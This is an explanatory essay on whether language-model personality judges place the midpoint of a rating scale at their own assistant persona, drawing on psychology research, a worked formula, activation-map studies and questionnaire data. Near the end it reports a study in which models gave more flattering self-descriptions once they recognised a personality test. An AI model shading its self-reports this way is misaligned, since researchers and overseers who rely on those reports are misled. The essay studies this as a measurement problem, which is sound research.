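# The assistant persona as a hidden neutral point when language models rate personality

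## What a trait judge measures, and what its neutral point means

Researchers and AI companies use large language models to rate the personality that a text shows. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether the 14:10 train stops at a certain town, and the chatbot correctly replies, "No. Take the 14:40." Someone then asks a second chat model to read the exchange and score the reply for warmth from 0 to 100, and it returns 20. That score clearly counts the reply as cold, but the standard of comparison is much less clear. It could be most people at a ticket window, most text messages about trains, or the answer the second model would have given.

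A trait judge is a language model prompted to rate how strongly a text shows a personality trait. The target is the model, fictional character or person it rates. The judge's neutral point is the trait level that it rates at the middle of the scale, here 50.

Many such ratings use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces the set to a 1936 inventory of 18,000 trait words. Psychologists spent half a century reducing that inventory with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups words that tend to apply to the same people. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a short description of each trait: an extraverted speaker is sociable, energetic and assertive; an agreeable one is cooperative, supportive,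 polite and empathetic; a conscientious one is organized and reliable; a neurotic one is anxious and insecure; and an open one is curious, creative and flexible. Warmth is not one of the five traits, though agreeableness comes closest to it. Research on how people form impressions of each other treats warmth as one of two main dimensions, along with competence.

Psychologists collect trait scores through self-reports, in which the target answers questions about itself, and observer ratings, in which someone else describes the target. Researchers have used self-report with language models by giving them standard questionnaires and deriving a profile from the answers. A trait judge instead produces observer ratings, which are impressions. Nagao and colleagues estimate the traits a reader would perceive in a dialogue and say they do not measure a "true" personality. A score of 20 for the train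 reply is therefore wrong only if suitable observers would have perceived something else, and somebody has to decide which observers are suitable.

The observer here is a chat model with a default character of its own, the assistant persona, which is helpful, warm and measured. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the model acquires it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue, and to do that well it must learn to simulate the people and characters in them. Developers then format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and use post-training to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the methods may include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (human preferences train a second model, whose scores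 are used to train the first) and training against a written specification of the character. Some of the warmth is deliberate. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models "to respond warmly and empathetically".

A model's default persona can persist even when the model is told to play a different one. Geng and colleagues told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to act out one end of a trait scale at a time. On 54 of the scales, one end was morally harmful. For 18 of those 54, a bare instruction produced fewer than 10 usable examples of the harmful end out of 150 attempts. When they cast the model as a fictional character known for the trait, none of the 54 scales had this shortfall.

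A chat model produces a rating the same way it produces any other reply. When someone asks for a warmth score, the model gives the number in the Assistant's turn, so on Marks and colleagues' account, the Assistant character does the rating. This conclusion is an inference from their account, and they are unsure how complete that account is.

### Three prompts and what they leave open

Geng and colleagues used a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to check whether Qwen's responses showed the intended trait. The judge received a scenario, a response and a pair of opposite words, such as warm and cold. A score of 0 meant that the response strongly reflected the first word, and 100 the second. A score of 50 meant that the response was "neutral and does not clearly reflect either end". The prompt does not specify whom the response should be neutral relative to. It also doesn't describe a strongly cold response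 or how cold a response must be to count as one. To score the train reply, the judge would have to supply everything about the scale except which end is warm and which is cold.

The researchers regard fine differences between scores as unreliable, and they keep only responses near either end of the scale, roughly below 30 or above 70. They also had four people label 100 of the responses. The people agreed with one another on 76% of them, and the judge agreed with the people on 73%. This is decent evidence that the judge can sort responses between the two ends, but almost no evidence about where 50 lies. The annotators could choose only one end, the other end or "hard to tell", and Qwen had written every response to show one end or the other.

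Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, describe more of the scale in words. They collected over 600 workplace emails, written by people and by models, from a game in which the player is a human resources officer who has to send awkward messages. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every paragraph from 1 to 7. On the empathy scale, 1 means "cold, no compromise or concern", 4 means "neutral or mixed tone" and 7 means "warm, accommodating, clearly empathetic". These descriptions leave less to interpretation, because a reader can look for a compromise or an expression of concern. The train reply volunteers a later train, which is mildly accommodating, but expresses no concern, so a 3 or a 4 seems defensible. However, a 4 covers both a bland email and one that swings between kindness and contempt, and the scale again gives no reference group for "neutral".

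The wording of a scale's endpoints also determines where it stops distinguishing between emails. One player's email refused a new father any exception to a return-to-office rule, in complete and formally polite sentences. Another threatened to kill an employee if he failed again. Both averaged 1.0 for empathy. Neither offers compromise or concern, so the wording for 1 fits both, and the judge's persona isn't needed to explain the tie. Only the formality scale, whose low end is "highly informal or blunt", separates them, with 4.0 for the refusal and 1.0 for the threat. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators, but on only four emails, far too few to show what people would rate a 4.

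Nagao and colleagues had a judge rate ten-turn dialogues from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "Moderate (unclear or neutral)", and told it to choose 3 whenever the evidence was weak. A moderately agreeable speaker therefore gets the same score as one who has revealed nothing. Human ratings show a similar ambiguity. Geng and colleagues used crowd-sourced ratings of fictional characters as their human reference, and many of the scales on which characters cluster near the midpoint, such as "Coke–Pepsi", hardly apply to them.

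### Five candidates for the middle

The middle of a warmth scale could stand for the average adult, the average text of that kind, the average assistant, the absence of the trait, or the judge itself. The choice makes a large difference to a single reply's score. The figures below are invented. Suppose warmth is measured in units, with zero for text that is neither warm nor cold, and the train reply sits at +5 because it mentions the later train without being asked. Suppose also that the judge starts from 50, adds one point for each unit the reply is above the neutral point, and subtracts one for each unit below it.

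| Neutral point | Its assumed warmth | Score of the train reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of the trait (neither warm nor cold) | 0 | 55 |
| Average text of that kind (short timetable answers) | +5 | 50 |
| Average adult answering a stranger | +20 | 35 |
| The judge itself | +35 | 20 |
| Average assistant | +40 | 15 |

The reply is the same in every row, and none of the scores comes from misreading it. A score of 20 is not enough to identify the row that produced it, because a judge that took the average adult as neutral would also return 20 if it read the reply as mildly hostile, at −10.

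Most of these neutral points suit some purpose. A psychologist will usually want the average adult in a stated population, because that is what a human norm is. The average text of the same kind is fairer to genres that are usually terse. A company comparing its chatbot with competitors may reasonably want the average assistant. The absence of the trait suits someone who wants to count friendly and unfriendly cues, but if the judge uses a scale that runs from no warmth to a great deal of it, absence moves from 50 to 0 and the train reply drops to about 5.

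Probably no one would choose the judge itself as the standard for warmth, but an assistant can be the right zero for other questions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used a judge to score, from 0 to 3, whether a model was playing an assigned role. The two lowest scores go to responses with no trace of the role, in which the model still identifies as itself, an AI assistant. The study was meant to measure distance from the assistant, and the judge's prompt defined the scale that way. A warmth scale could also have the assistant as its zero, even if nobody wrote that into the prompt.

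### The persona anchoring hypothesis

When a prompt doesn't define the neutral point, a chat model rating a personality trait places the middle of the scale at or near the level of its own assistant persona. Its scores then measure how far a target is from that persona, while the user reads them as distance from an ordinary person.

This is a hypothesis, and no published study appears to have tested it directly. Chat models sometimes call themselves neutral. When Opper, a software vendor, asked several models how others would describe their personality, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "helpful, articulate, and neutral". In a similar exercise by Opper, Gemini 3 Flash Preview claimed "unwavering neutrality". These self-reports are anecdotes, and "neutral" in them probably means impartial, which has no bearing on where a model would put the middle of a warmth scale.

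The emails give a reason to doubt the strongest version of the idea, that a judge places its own persona at the neutral point. Nguyen and colleagues found that emails written by models cluster at high empathy and high formality, while human emails are spread more widely. If Gemini 3 Flash, the chat model that scored them, had placed its own persona at 4, emails from other models with much the same manner should have scored near 4, but they scored well above it. However, the scale described what to look for at 1 and 7, so the judge had less need of a standard of its own. One of the game's five scenarios also explicitly asked for a warm email, so the models may have written more warmly there than they usually do. A judge might still use its own persona as neutral on a barer scale, such as the one from 0 to 100.

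A judge can also draw on what it has learned about how people see each other, and Qwen has evidently learned a good deal. Geng and colleagues compared how 385 traits relate to one another inside Qwen with how they relate in millions of human ratings, and the two patterns correlated at 0.77. But this comparison only covers which traits go together. Adding ten points to every human rating would not change the correlation, so even a close match does not determine the neutral point.

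Persona anchoring is easy to confuse with better-known faults in judges. Severity is a judge's general tendency to give low or high scores whatever the trait or target, so a severe judge would mark the train reply down for curiosity and orderliness too. Halo is the spread of a general good or bad impression into ratings of separate traits, as when a reply that seems rude also loses points for competence. Self-preference, the subject of *Play Favorites* (2025) by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, is a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. (Some of the evidence for it may have a duller cause. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* raises the possibility that a judge misjudges answers to questions it cannot itself answer, whoever wrote them.)

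The usual protection against self-preference is a judge from another company, but it may do nothing about persona anchoring. To avoid self-preference, Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write their dialogues and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate them. They then repeated the English ratings with a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism and only 0.50 for agreeableness. If both companies train a warm assistant, both judges could share a neutral point that few people share, and agreement between them would not reveal it. Nagao and colleagues also note that consistency between two model judges does not establish that people would give the same scores. The neutral point might equally differ from judge to judge, in which case a score would lose its meaning whenever a laboratory changed judges. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026)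 warns that models with different training may diverge even when each one's judgments look plausible.

If the hypothesis holds, it would most obviously mislead researchers who profile models, since a published finding that a model is "low in warmth" could just mean that the model differs from the judge. The problem is less visible for developers who train characters. Suppose a developer collects examples of cold speech by keeping every reply that scores below 30. The train reply scores 35 against the average adult in the table, which would exclude it, but it scores 20 against the judge and is included, so the character learns coldness from replies that are merely short. A developer who wants an ordinary person and trains towards 50 would end up with a character as warm as the judge. Auditors, who score transcripts of deployed systems for bad conduct, would flag curt, correct answers as hostile,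 while a reply gushing enough to strike most readers as odd could score 50.

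## How a rater's own personality can become the zero point

Human raters often disagree about the same person, partly because of what the raters themselves are like. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1950s, and without direct tests on language models, their results are the best available guide to persona anchoring. Some studies find contrast, in which people measure others against themselves, so a very tidy person finds most colleagues messy. This is what persona anchoring would look like in a human rater. Other studies find assimilation, in which people describe others as resembling themselves, so the tidy person finds most colleagues fairly tidy. A warm judge that assimilated would rate ordinary people as warmer than they are.

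### Using oneself as the norm

The closest human parallel to persona anchoring comes from *Evidence for Egocentric Comparison in Social Judgment* (Dunning and Hayes, 1996). Dunning and Hayes proposed that people disagree about others' traits and abilities because each person recalls their own behavior and treats it as the norm. In their first study, 71% of participants said they had compared the target's behavior with their own.

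People don't always report accurately how they reached a judgment, so it helps that the other two studies measured speed. Participants described their own behavior more quickly after judging someone else's, which makes sense if the judging had already brought their own behavior to mind. In all three studies, participants' judgments of the other person were related to their own behavior. In two, the link was strongest among participants who showed the clearest signs of having thought about themselves.

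Suppose two people read about a student who works ten hours a week. On this account, a reader who works 25 hours will tend to call the student lazy, and one who works five will tend to call the student diligent. But a reader's own habits need not be the only standard. If the 25-hour reader also knows that ten hours is about average, they will rate the student somewhere between "lazy" and "typical".

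How much the self matters also seems to depend on the task. Markus, Smith and Moreland argued in 1985 that a person's self-concept may influence the whole process of perceiving someone else. *The role of self-schemas in going beyond the information given* narrowed that claim. It compared people who rated themselves very high in independence with people who did not, as both groups evaluated, remembered and made predictions about another person. The groups performed alike when the tasks used directly accessible information, but differed widely when the tasks required inference or conjecture.

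If trait judges resembled these participants, their persona would matter least when they check for specific cues and most when they form a general impression. A judge can see in the text whether the reply about the 14:40 train mentions an alternative, but it has to infer whether the speaker is a cold person. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 with no descriptions, the judge also has to infer what the numbers mean. This extrapolates from one trait in human participants, but it is consistent with the workplace email results, where a judge using a scale with described endpoints showed no sign of treating its own manner as the midpoint.

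Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland had earlier proposed a theory of attitudes in which contrast and assimilation both occur. They treated a person's own stance on an issue as an anchor that makes nearby statements seem nearer than they are and distant ones seem further away. If the same holds for personality, a warm judge would overstate its resemblance to a fairly warm character and exaggerate the coldness of a blunt one.

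### Agreeable people describe others as agreeable

In 1955 Lee Cronbach pointed out that raters who project their own traits onto others can appear insightful. If the target happens to resemble them, their description will be accurate even if they paid the target no attention. Psychologists call this tendency to see others as like oneself "assumed similarity". Language models could make the same error. A model that rated everyone as being as warm as itself would score other assistants quite accurately, so a validation study that used only assistants as targets would miss the problem.

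Researchers usually measure assumed similarity by correlating people's descriptions of themselves with their descriptions of others. Wood, Harms and Vazire (2010) did this with three groups of American students in *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests*. A positive correlation in the table means that people who rated themselves high on a trait also tended to rate others high on it.

| Raters | People they rated | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
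|---|---|---|---|
| 165 undergraduates | The other members of a group of five friends | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 364 first-year students in dormitories | Up to three randomly chosen residents of the same floor | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 311 fraternity and sorority members | Up to three other members, chosen almost at random | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The agreeableness results point to assimilation. If agreeable students had used themselves as the norm, they should have rated their neighbors as rather disagreeable, and the correlations would have been negative. The dormitory result is the most useful of the three because the university had assigned new students to dormitories at random. Friends choose each other, so some of the similarity in the first group may have been real. The first group also had to give each friend a different score on every item, which suppresses any general tendency to rate high or low.

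These correlations look small partly because each one uses a rating of a single person, which is quite noisy. Wood and colleagues also estimate how strongly a rater's trait predicts how they see people in general. They divide the correlation by the square root of a second correlation, the one between the scores that the same rater gives two different targets. In the dormitories, the second correlation was 0.21 for agreeableness, so the first rises from 0.29 to about 0.63.

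Agreeable dormitory residents also rated their neighbors as more extraverted, conscientious, emotionally stable and open, and self-rated agreeableness predicted each of these ratings better than the raters' own level of that trait did. Wood and colleagues ran a factor analysis and found that one dimension, how positively raters saw other people, accounted for most of what their rating habits had in common. The habit was also fairly stable over time. Among 158 fraternity and sorority members who rated different people a year apart, the estimated correlation between the two years was 0.69.

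A general habit of this kind is closer to severity and halo than to projection. In the first group, for example, narcissistic students rated their friends lower on all five traits, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Projection is an unlikely explanation, because it would require narcissists to have a low opinion of themselves.

Some of the link between self-ratings and ratings of others may reflect how people use numbers. A student who favors the top of the scale will use it for everyone, including himself. Wood and colleagues partly addressed this by having peers rate the raters. In the fraternities and sororities, raters' agreeableness correlated with how positively they saw others at 0.33 when they rated their own agreeableness and at 0.13 when their peers rated it. Scale habits may therefore explain a good part of the effect, but the correlation stayed positive.

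The two lines of research may conflict because their participants had different tasks. Dunning and Hayes had participants judge a target's behavior, which invites them to compare it with what they would have done themselves. The students in the other studies rated people they had lived alongside for months or known for years, and how much they liked those people probably affected every answer. A trait judge that scores one short reply has a task more like the first. Agreeableness may also be a special case, because thinking well of others is part of being agreeable, while being talkative gives no one a reason to think others are talkative. The near-zero correlations for extraversion fit that explanation. Both explanations are conjectures, so the sign of the effect in a new kind of rater is still unknown.

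### Standards that come from a group

A rater's standard can also come from the people around the rater. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect and illustrate it with height. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country will feel a little tall, and a man of 5 feet 11 in the second will feel a little short. If both rate themselves from "short" to "tall", the shorter man gets the higher score.

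Heine and colleagues were studying the common belief that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they give more weight to their group's goals. Questionnaires had largely failed to show this difference. The researchers found 76 comparisons in the literature, 42 in the expected direction and 34 in the other, a split that chance could easily produce. Yet when they showed a widely used questionnaire to 14 academics who specialized in Japan, the group as a whole expected the difference on all 23 items.

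To test whether the standard of comparison was responsible, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each participant filled in the questionnaire three times, once in its usual form, once with each item introduced by "Compared to most Japanese", and once with "Compared to most North Americans". They report the results as eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a difference explains.

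With no reference group in the wording, the expected cultural pattern was barely detectable, at 0.03. When participants compared themselves with the other culture, it rose to 0.31. When they compared themselves with their own culture, the pattern reversed, at 0.08. The people and the items were the same each time, so this is good evidence that an unstated standard can hide or reverse a difference.

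The participants may have been repeating stereotypes about the two countries, so Heine and colleagues also analyzed questionnaires that mentioned no reference group, completed by about 1,700 other people. European-Canadians differed from Asian-Canadians in the expected way, and so did Japanese people who had spent time in the West from those who had not. The overall difference between Canada and Japan did not follow this pattern. This would be expected if people in the same country share a standard, although the effects within each country were small, at 0.04.

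Researchers still disagree about the wider importance of the reference-group effect. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls it an "alleged" challenge and tests its premise with two large international surveys. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* used anchoring vignettes to test whether standards for that trait differ between countries.

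These studies concern how people rate themselves, but Heine and colleagues build on earlier work in which raters apply a shifting standard to others. In their example, a professor calls a colleague "not very bright", but if he ended up in prison, the other prisoners might think him a genius. The professor is judging him by the standards of professors, and her own intelligence may have nothing to do with her rating.

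A trait judge that shows a bias may be using the average assistant as its zero point, rather than itself. It might do this because the target is a chatbot, or because it thinks of a typical conversation as one with an assistant. Assistants have similar manners, so the scores would be nearly the same either way. The two explanations would lead to different scores when the target is a person. A judge that adapts its standard to the target's group would compare a ticket clerk with other ticket clerks, and would show no bias towards the assistant.

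### What may not carry over to a language model

Language models may lack at least two of the mechanisms that psychologists propose for people. One is the motive to protect a flattering view of oneself, which often shapes how people judge others, for instance when they hold a rival to a high standard. A model has no obvious stake in such a comparison, although it may have learned to imitate people who do. Explanations that rely only on the limits of how people process information could apply to models more easily.

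The second is memory of oneself. Dunning and Hayes' speed results make sense because people can recall how they have behaved. A chat model in a fresh conversation normally has no record of its earlier replies, but it has strong tendencies to reply in certain ways and could in principle use these as a standard. Since a model works by predicting text, it might register a curt answer as unlike what the Assistant would have written. Any effect of this on the warmth score is conjecture, especially since the judge reads the curt answer as a quotation from someone else and was trained on text from many kinds of speakers.

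Marks and colleagues' account gives another reason to expect the opposite effect. It implies that the rating comes from a warm character built out of what the model has learned about people. If so, that character should rate others as warm people do, and the warm people in Wood and colleagues' studies rated generously. Training may add to this generosity if it rewards encouragement. The human evidence therefore shows that both persona anchoring and assimilation are possible but gives no strong reason to favor either, so the size and direction of the effect have to be measured for each trait.

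### A formula for the shifted zero

A single formula can cover both directions:

**rating = 50 + b(T − kJ) + error**

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100. T is the target's level of the trait and J is the judge's own level, both in standard deviations from the human norm. The standard deviation measures spread, and for a trait that follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The number b is how many points the judge adds for each standard deviation. The error term covers everything else, such as misreadings and chance variation between runs.

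In the formula, k sets the neutral point. The neutral point is the human norm when k = 0, halfway between the norm and the judge's own personality when k = 0.5, and the judge's own personality when k = 1, which is the strongest version of persona anchoring. The formula represents assimilation with values of k below 0, which move the neutral point to the far side of the human norm from the judge, so that an average person is scored as leaning towards the judge's personality.

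In this example, the trait is warmth, b = 15 and J = +1.5, so the judge is warmer than about 93% of people. These values and the targets in the table are invented. The scores leave out the error term.

| Target | T | k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another assistant | +1.5 | 83.75 | 72.5 | 61.25 | 50 |
| Average person | 0 | 61.25 | 50 | 38.75 | 27.5 |
| Blunt character | −1 | 46.25 | 35 | 23.75 | 12.5 |
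| Cold character | −2 | 31.25 | 20 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Very cold character | −2.5 | 23.75 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0 |

For an average person and a fully anchored judge, T − kJ is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, so the rating is 50 + 15 × (−1.5) = 27.5. The same calculation gives −2.5 for the cold character and −10 for the very cold one. Both are recorded as 0, the lowest score on the scale.

"Assimilation" has a slightly looser meaning in this formula than in Sherif and Hovland's theory. A single value of k moves every target in the same direction by the same amount, whereas in their theory the direction depends on how far the target is from the judge.

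### What the shift leaves intact

Full anchoring subtracts 22.5 points from every target until scores reach an end of the scale. The blunt character is 15 points below the average person whether k = 0 or k = 1. Rankings and correlations with any other measure also stay the same. A developer who uses one judge to find out which of two characters is warmer, or whether a round of training made a character warmer, would get the right answer either way. Heine and colleagues similarly argue that, in human questionnaires, the reference-group effect is in theory a problem for comparisons between groups with different standards, but not for comparisons among people who share a standard.

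Conclusions that depend on where the zero lies are less reliable. A person of average warmth scores 27.5, which most readers would take to mean "cold". If warmth follows a bell curve, the share of people scored below 50 rises from half with a k = 0 judge to 93% with a k = 1 judge.

Changing k also changes how many people a threshold selects. The developer's filter for cold speech, which keeps everything below 30, would select about 9% of people with k = 0 and about 57%, including the average person, with k = 1.

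Comparisons with human norms can be wrong even when the numbers look normal. Suppose a company knows that people average 50 on a warmth scale when other people rate them, and a model judge also gives the company's chatbot a 50. The company would conclude that its chatbot is about as warm as the average person. But if the judge were fully anchored and had J = +1.5, the chatbot would be one and a half standard deviations warmer than the average person.

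Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison, as changing the country does in the height example. Suppose one fully anchored judge has J = +0.5 and another has J = +1.5. The first gives a slightly cool character at −0.5 a score of 35, and the second gives an average person a score of 27.5. Anyone comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the cool character is warmer than the average person.

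### Where scores hit the end of the scale

Anchoring destroys information at the bottom of the scale because more of the coldest targets get the same score of 0. With k = 0, a target scores 0 only if it is at least 3.33 standard deviations colder than average, which is true of about one person in 2,300. With k = 1, the cutoff is only 1.83 standard deviations, which includes about one person in 30. Researchers who study deliberately cold characters will often be working in that range.

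Once two targets both score 0, their ranking is lost, and correlations that rely on it weaken. Averaging many ratings recovers very little. Suppose chance errors have a standard deviation of five points. Occasional upward errors will lift a few scores above 0, but the cold character will still average about 1.0 and the very cold one about 0.04, compared with a gap of 7.5 points when k = 0. Adding 22.5 points back afterwards would not restore the gap either, because the ratings never contained it.

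Assimilation causes the same problem at the top of the scale. With k = −0.5, the judge adds 11.25 points to every target's rating, so a character at +3 would reach 106.25, which the scale caps at 100. A researcher could then no longer tell very warm characters from extremely warm ones, though the cold ones would stay distinct.

### What a low score cannot settle

The formula contains k and J only as a product, so researchers cannot separate them using one judge's warmth scores. A judge with k = 1 and J = 1.5 gives the same scores as one with k = 0.75 and J = 2. So does a severe judge that uses the human norm but takes 22.5 points off every score. To estimate k, researchers need J to vary, for example by giving the same judge different personas.

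Comparing scores across traits helps somewhat in telling a severe judge from an anchored one. A severe judge takes the same number of points off every trait, while an anchored judge takes off b × k × J, which depends on its own level of each trait. If its caution is at +1.0, it will take 15 points off caution scores. If it is exactly as extraverted as the average person, its extraversion scores will be unaffected. If its bluntness is at −1, it will add 15 points to bluntness scores, so it will rate ordinary people as both cold and blunt.

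A halo effect can produce part of this pattern. "Blunt" and "cold" are both mildly unflattering, so a judge that rated people negatively in general would produce both results. Wood and colleagues found that human raters do vary along a single dimension of how positively they see others. Traits without an obviously good end make a better test, because a general bad impression should not shift those ratings in either direction.

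The formula also assumes that k is the same for every target. If Sherif and Hovland's pattern held for personality, the judge would rate targets similar to itself too high and distant ones too low. Suppose a fairly warm character should score 65 and a blunt one 35. If the judge adds five points to the first and takes five from the second, the gap grows from 30 points to 40. This would distort differences between targets too, so the earlier result about differences and correlations would no longer hold.

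### Ratings without a direction

A warmth score has a sign because a target can be warmer or colder than the neutral point. Ratings of how "unusual" or "eccentric" someone is mostly have no sign, because a person can be unusual by being very cold or very warm. The natural way to measure unusualness is therefore as distance from the neutral point in any direction.

With two traits, the distance comes from Pythagoras' theorem:

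**distance = √[(T₁ − kJ₁)² + (T₂ − kJ₂)²]**

Suppose the judge is at +1.5 for warmth and +1.0 for caution, an average person is at 0 for both, and a gushing character is at +3 for warmth and 0 for caution. The average person is √(1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.80 from the judge. The gushing character is also 1.80 away, because it differs from the judge by 1.5 on warmth, in the other direction, and by 1.0 on caution. A fully anchored judge would therefore rate the two as equally unusual.

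| Target | Warmth, caution | Distance from the human norm (k = 0) | Distance from the judge (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Blunt person | −1, 0 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| Another assistant | +1.5, +1.0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Gushing character | +3, 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 |

Anchoring changes the ranking here even though no score has reached the end of a scale. The gushing character is the strangest of the four by the human norm, and the blunt person is only mildly unusual. If the judge's own personality is the reference point, the blunt person becomes the strangest, and the other assistant is not unusual at all, though most people would find it noticeably warm and careful.

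The effect depends heavily on how strong the anchoring is. At k = 0.5, the blunt person is 1.82 from the neutral point and the gushing character is 2.30, so those two remain in the human order. They change places only when k exceeds two-thirds, and the average person and the gushing character tie only at k = 1. These results also assume that a judge weighs the two traits equally and combines them in this way, an assumption made for convenience and not based on any measurement.

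This error is harder to correct than a shift in warmth. Someone who knew that a judge took 22.5 points off every warmth score could add them back to any score above the floor. No fixed adjustment would correct the "unusual" scores, because the error is positive for the average person, negative for the gushing character and different for each new target. Correcting them would require knowing the target's position on every trait the judge had taken into account, which the "unusual" score does not show. Signed ratings preserve some of that information. For example, the same fully anchored judge would give the average person 27.5 for warmth and the gushing character 72.5.

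## Finding where the judge's own persona lies

An anchored judge's error depends on J, its own level of each trait, so the hypothesis predicts a skew only on traits where J differs from the human norm. Testing for this skew requires measuring J for each trait first. Researchers could estimate J from the model's internal activity, its answers to personality questionnaires, or people's ratings of its replies.

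### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play and located the default assistant among them. The researchers started with 275 roles, from editor and bartender to ghost and swarm. They wrote five instructions for each role and had each model answer the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

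GPT-4.1-mini then judged how fully the model had taken on each role, and the researchers discarded responses in which it had not. For the remaining responses, they recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these over each role's responses to get a list of numbers, or vector, for that role. Some roles got two vectors, one for responses in which the model played the role fully and one for those in which it still identified as an AI. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

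The researchers next used principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which a set of points varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Finally, they had the model answer the same questions while speaking as itself and placed the average of those responses on the map.

The assistant's position on each of the top ten components was measured as a fraction of the distance between the two most extreme roles. On the first component, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The first component was also very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters tend to lie at the opposite end from the assistant. Evaluator and reviewer are among the five roles closest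 to the assistant's end in Qwen and Llama, and examiner is among the five closest in Gemma.

A trait judge does an evaluator's job, so this suggests that a model asked to judge stays in its default persona. In the study's simulated conversations, requests for bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist, kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell. A request to rate a reply from 0 to 100 is a tightly bounded task, so it probably keeps the judge near the assistant end too.

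However, the researchers did not record activations while a model rated personality. A judge's prompt also contains the target's text, and a long transcript of someone in distress might move the judge away from its default persona, as a conversation with a distressed user does. This is conjecture, but a judge may not have the same persona for every target.

### Halfway between a healer and a saboteur

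Qwen's third component has caregivers, counselors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. The researchers loosely read it as running from empathetic to blunt, with a question mark after the label. If they are right, Qwen's assistant is in the middle range on the component that most resembles warmth, and a judge in the middle might have no skew on warmth.

That reading of the map is incomplete. The label comes only from looking at which roles fall at each end, and several of the "blunt" roles are better described as secretive or criminal. The third component also covers only the differences that the first two don't account for. If assistant-like roles are generally warmer than tricksters and ghosts, the first component already includes that part of warmth.

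The study also mapped 240 traits directly. The traits closest to Llama's default assistant included patient, diplomatic and supportive, while Gemma's included calm, methodical and conscientious. If both models rate people relative to their own default persona, Llama might rate ordinary people as undiplomatic and Gemma might rate them as disorganized.

A more basic problem is that these distances are relative to other roles rather than to human norms. The most extreme roles on the list set the ends of each component, and the list was not meant to represent a population. Suppose the saboteur is four standard deviations colder than the average person and the healer is four warmer. A judge with J = +1.5, as in the earlier examples, would be 2.5 standard deviations from the warm end, or 0.31 of the full range of 8. That is within the 0.27 to 0.50 where the study found the assistant. Any J from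 −1.84 to +1.84 would also be within it, measured from the nearer end. The assistant is only 0.03 from the end of the first component, but that does not make it unusual by human standards, because consultants and analysts are near that end too.

An experiment with base models, which have not had post-training, comes closest to comparing the assistant with people. The researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant end while they completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models then mentioned more traits related to agreeableness, such as friendly and kind. Gemma mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, and Llama fewer traits related to openness. Base models imitate the people who write such sentences, so this hints that J is positive for agreeableness. The experiment gives no figure for J, because the size of the shift depends on how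 hard the researchers pushed.

### Asking the judge about itself

Personality questionnaires have human norms, so they can give J in the right units. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the average of 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire on several OpenAI models, alongside human data. The last two columns below are calculated from its data and show what GPT-5's answers would imply if the model were a fully anchored judge with b = 15.

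| Trait | Human mean (standard deviation) | GPT-5 mean | Implied J | Shift in its ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.69 | +1.08 | −16 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.69 | +1.56 | −23 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.10 | −0.09 | +1 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.27 | +0.85 | −13 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 2.11 | −1.06 | +16 |

There are good reasons not to take these figures at face value. If we did, the hypothesis would predict that GPT-5 rates ordinary people as disorganized and anxious but gets their extraversion about right.

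Models describe themselves more flatteringly when they can tell that they are taking a personality test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. GPT-4 scored 3.64 for agreeableness when it saw one question at a time and 4.41 when it saw twenty. Across the five traits, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to recognize a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had a similar effect to showing it five questions. These models are now old, but the result shows how easily J can change by a full standard deviation without any change to the judge.

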